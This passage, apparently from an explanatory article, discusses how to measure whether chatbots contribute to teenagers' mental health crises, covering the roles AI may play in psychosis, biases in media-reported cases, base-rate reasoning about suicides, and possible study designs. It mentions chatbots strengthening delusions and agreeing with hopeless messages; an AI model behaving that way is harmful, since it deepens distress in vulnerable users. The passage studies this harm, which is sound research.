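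A chatbot may also contribute to a crisis without being its only cause. Nagata and colleagues describe a review of cases of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) that identified four possible roles for AI. A chatbot might trigger new symptoms through intense use, strengthen existing symptoms, help develop a delusion over many conversations, or become the subject of the delusion. Chat logs can help distinguish these roles, for instance by showing whether a strange belief first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's.

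Estimating how common such harm is requires different evidence. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases reported in the media, which found that the most severe outcomes occurred disproportionately among adolescents. But journalists are probably more likely to report the death of a 14-year-old than the hospitalisation of a 45-year-old, which could produce this pattern even if adolescents were at no greater risk.

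Some teenagers who die by suicide will inevitably have used chatbots, because so many teenagers now do. Suppose 1,500 teenagers in a country die by suicide in a year, and 30% of teenagers use a chatbot every day, as Pew found in the United States. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 450 of those who died would have been daily users. The true number would probably be higher, because distressed teenagers are more likely to turn to chatbots. Many of these users' families would find upsetting conversations.

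Cases can understate harm too, since some families never see the conversations and others don't want to talk to a lawyer or a reporter. They also leave out teenagers whom a chatbot persuaded to call a crisis line, because that doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

To estimate a rate, researchers need to know how many teenagers used a chatbot, how many of them had a crisis, and how many similar teenagers had a crisis without using a chatbot. Companies have the first number, and hospitals have much of the information for the other two, so someone would have to link their records while protecting the teenagers' privacy. Hopkins and colleagues call for public reporting of harms after a chatbot's release, like the systems that track side effects of medicines.

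Researchers could also use chat logs to compare the two days before a teenager's crisis with two ordinary days a month earlier. Because each teenager would be compared with themselves, a difficult home or long-standing depression couldn't explain a difference. A sudden increase in chatting would still be ambiguous, since a terrible day can both cause a crisis and make a teenager want to talk. Researchers would therefore have to check whether crises followed more often when the chatbot had agreed with a hopeless message than when it had questioned the message or suggested telling someone.
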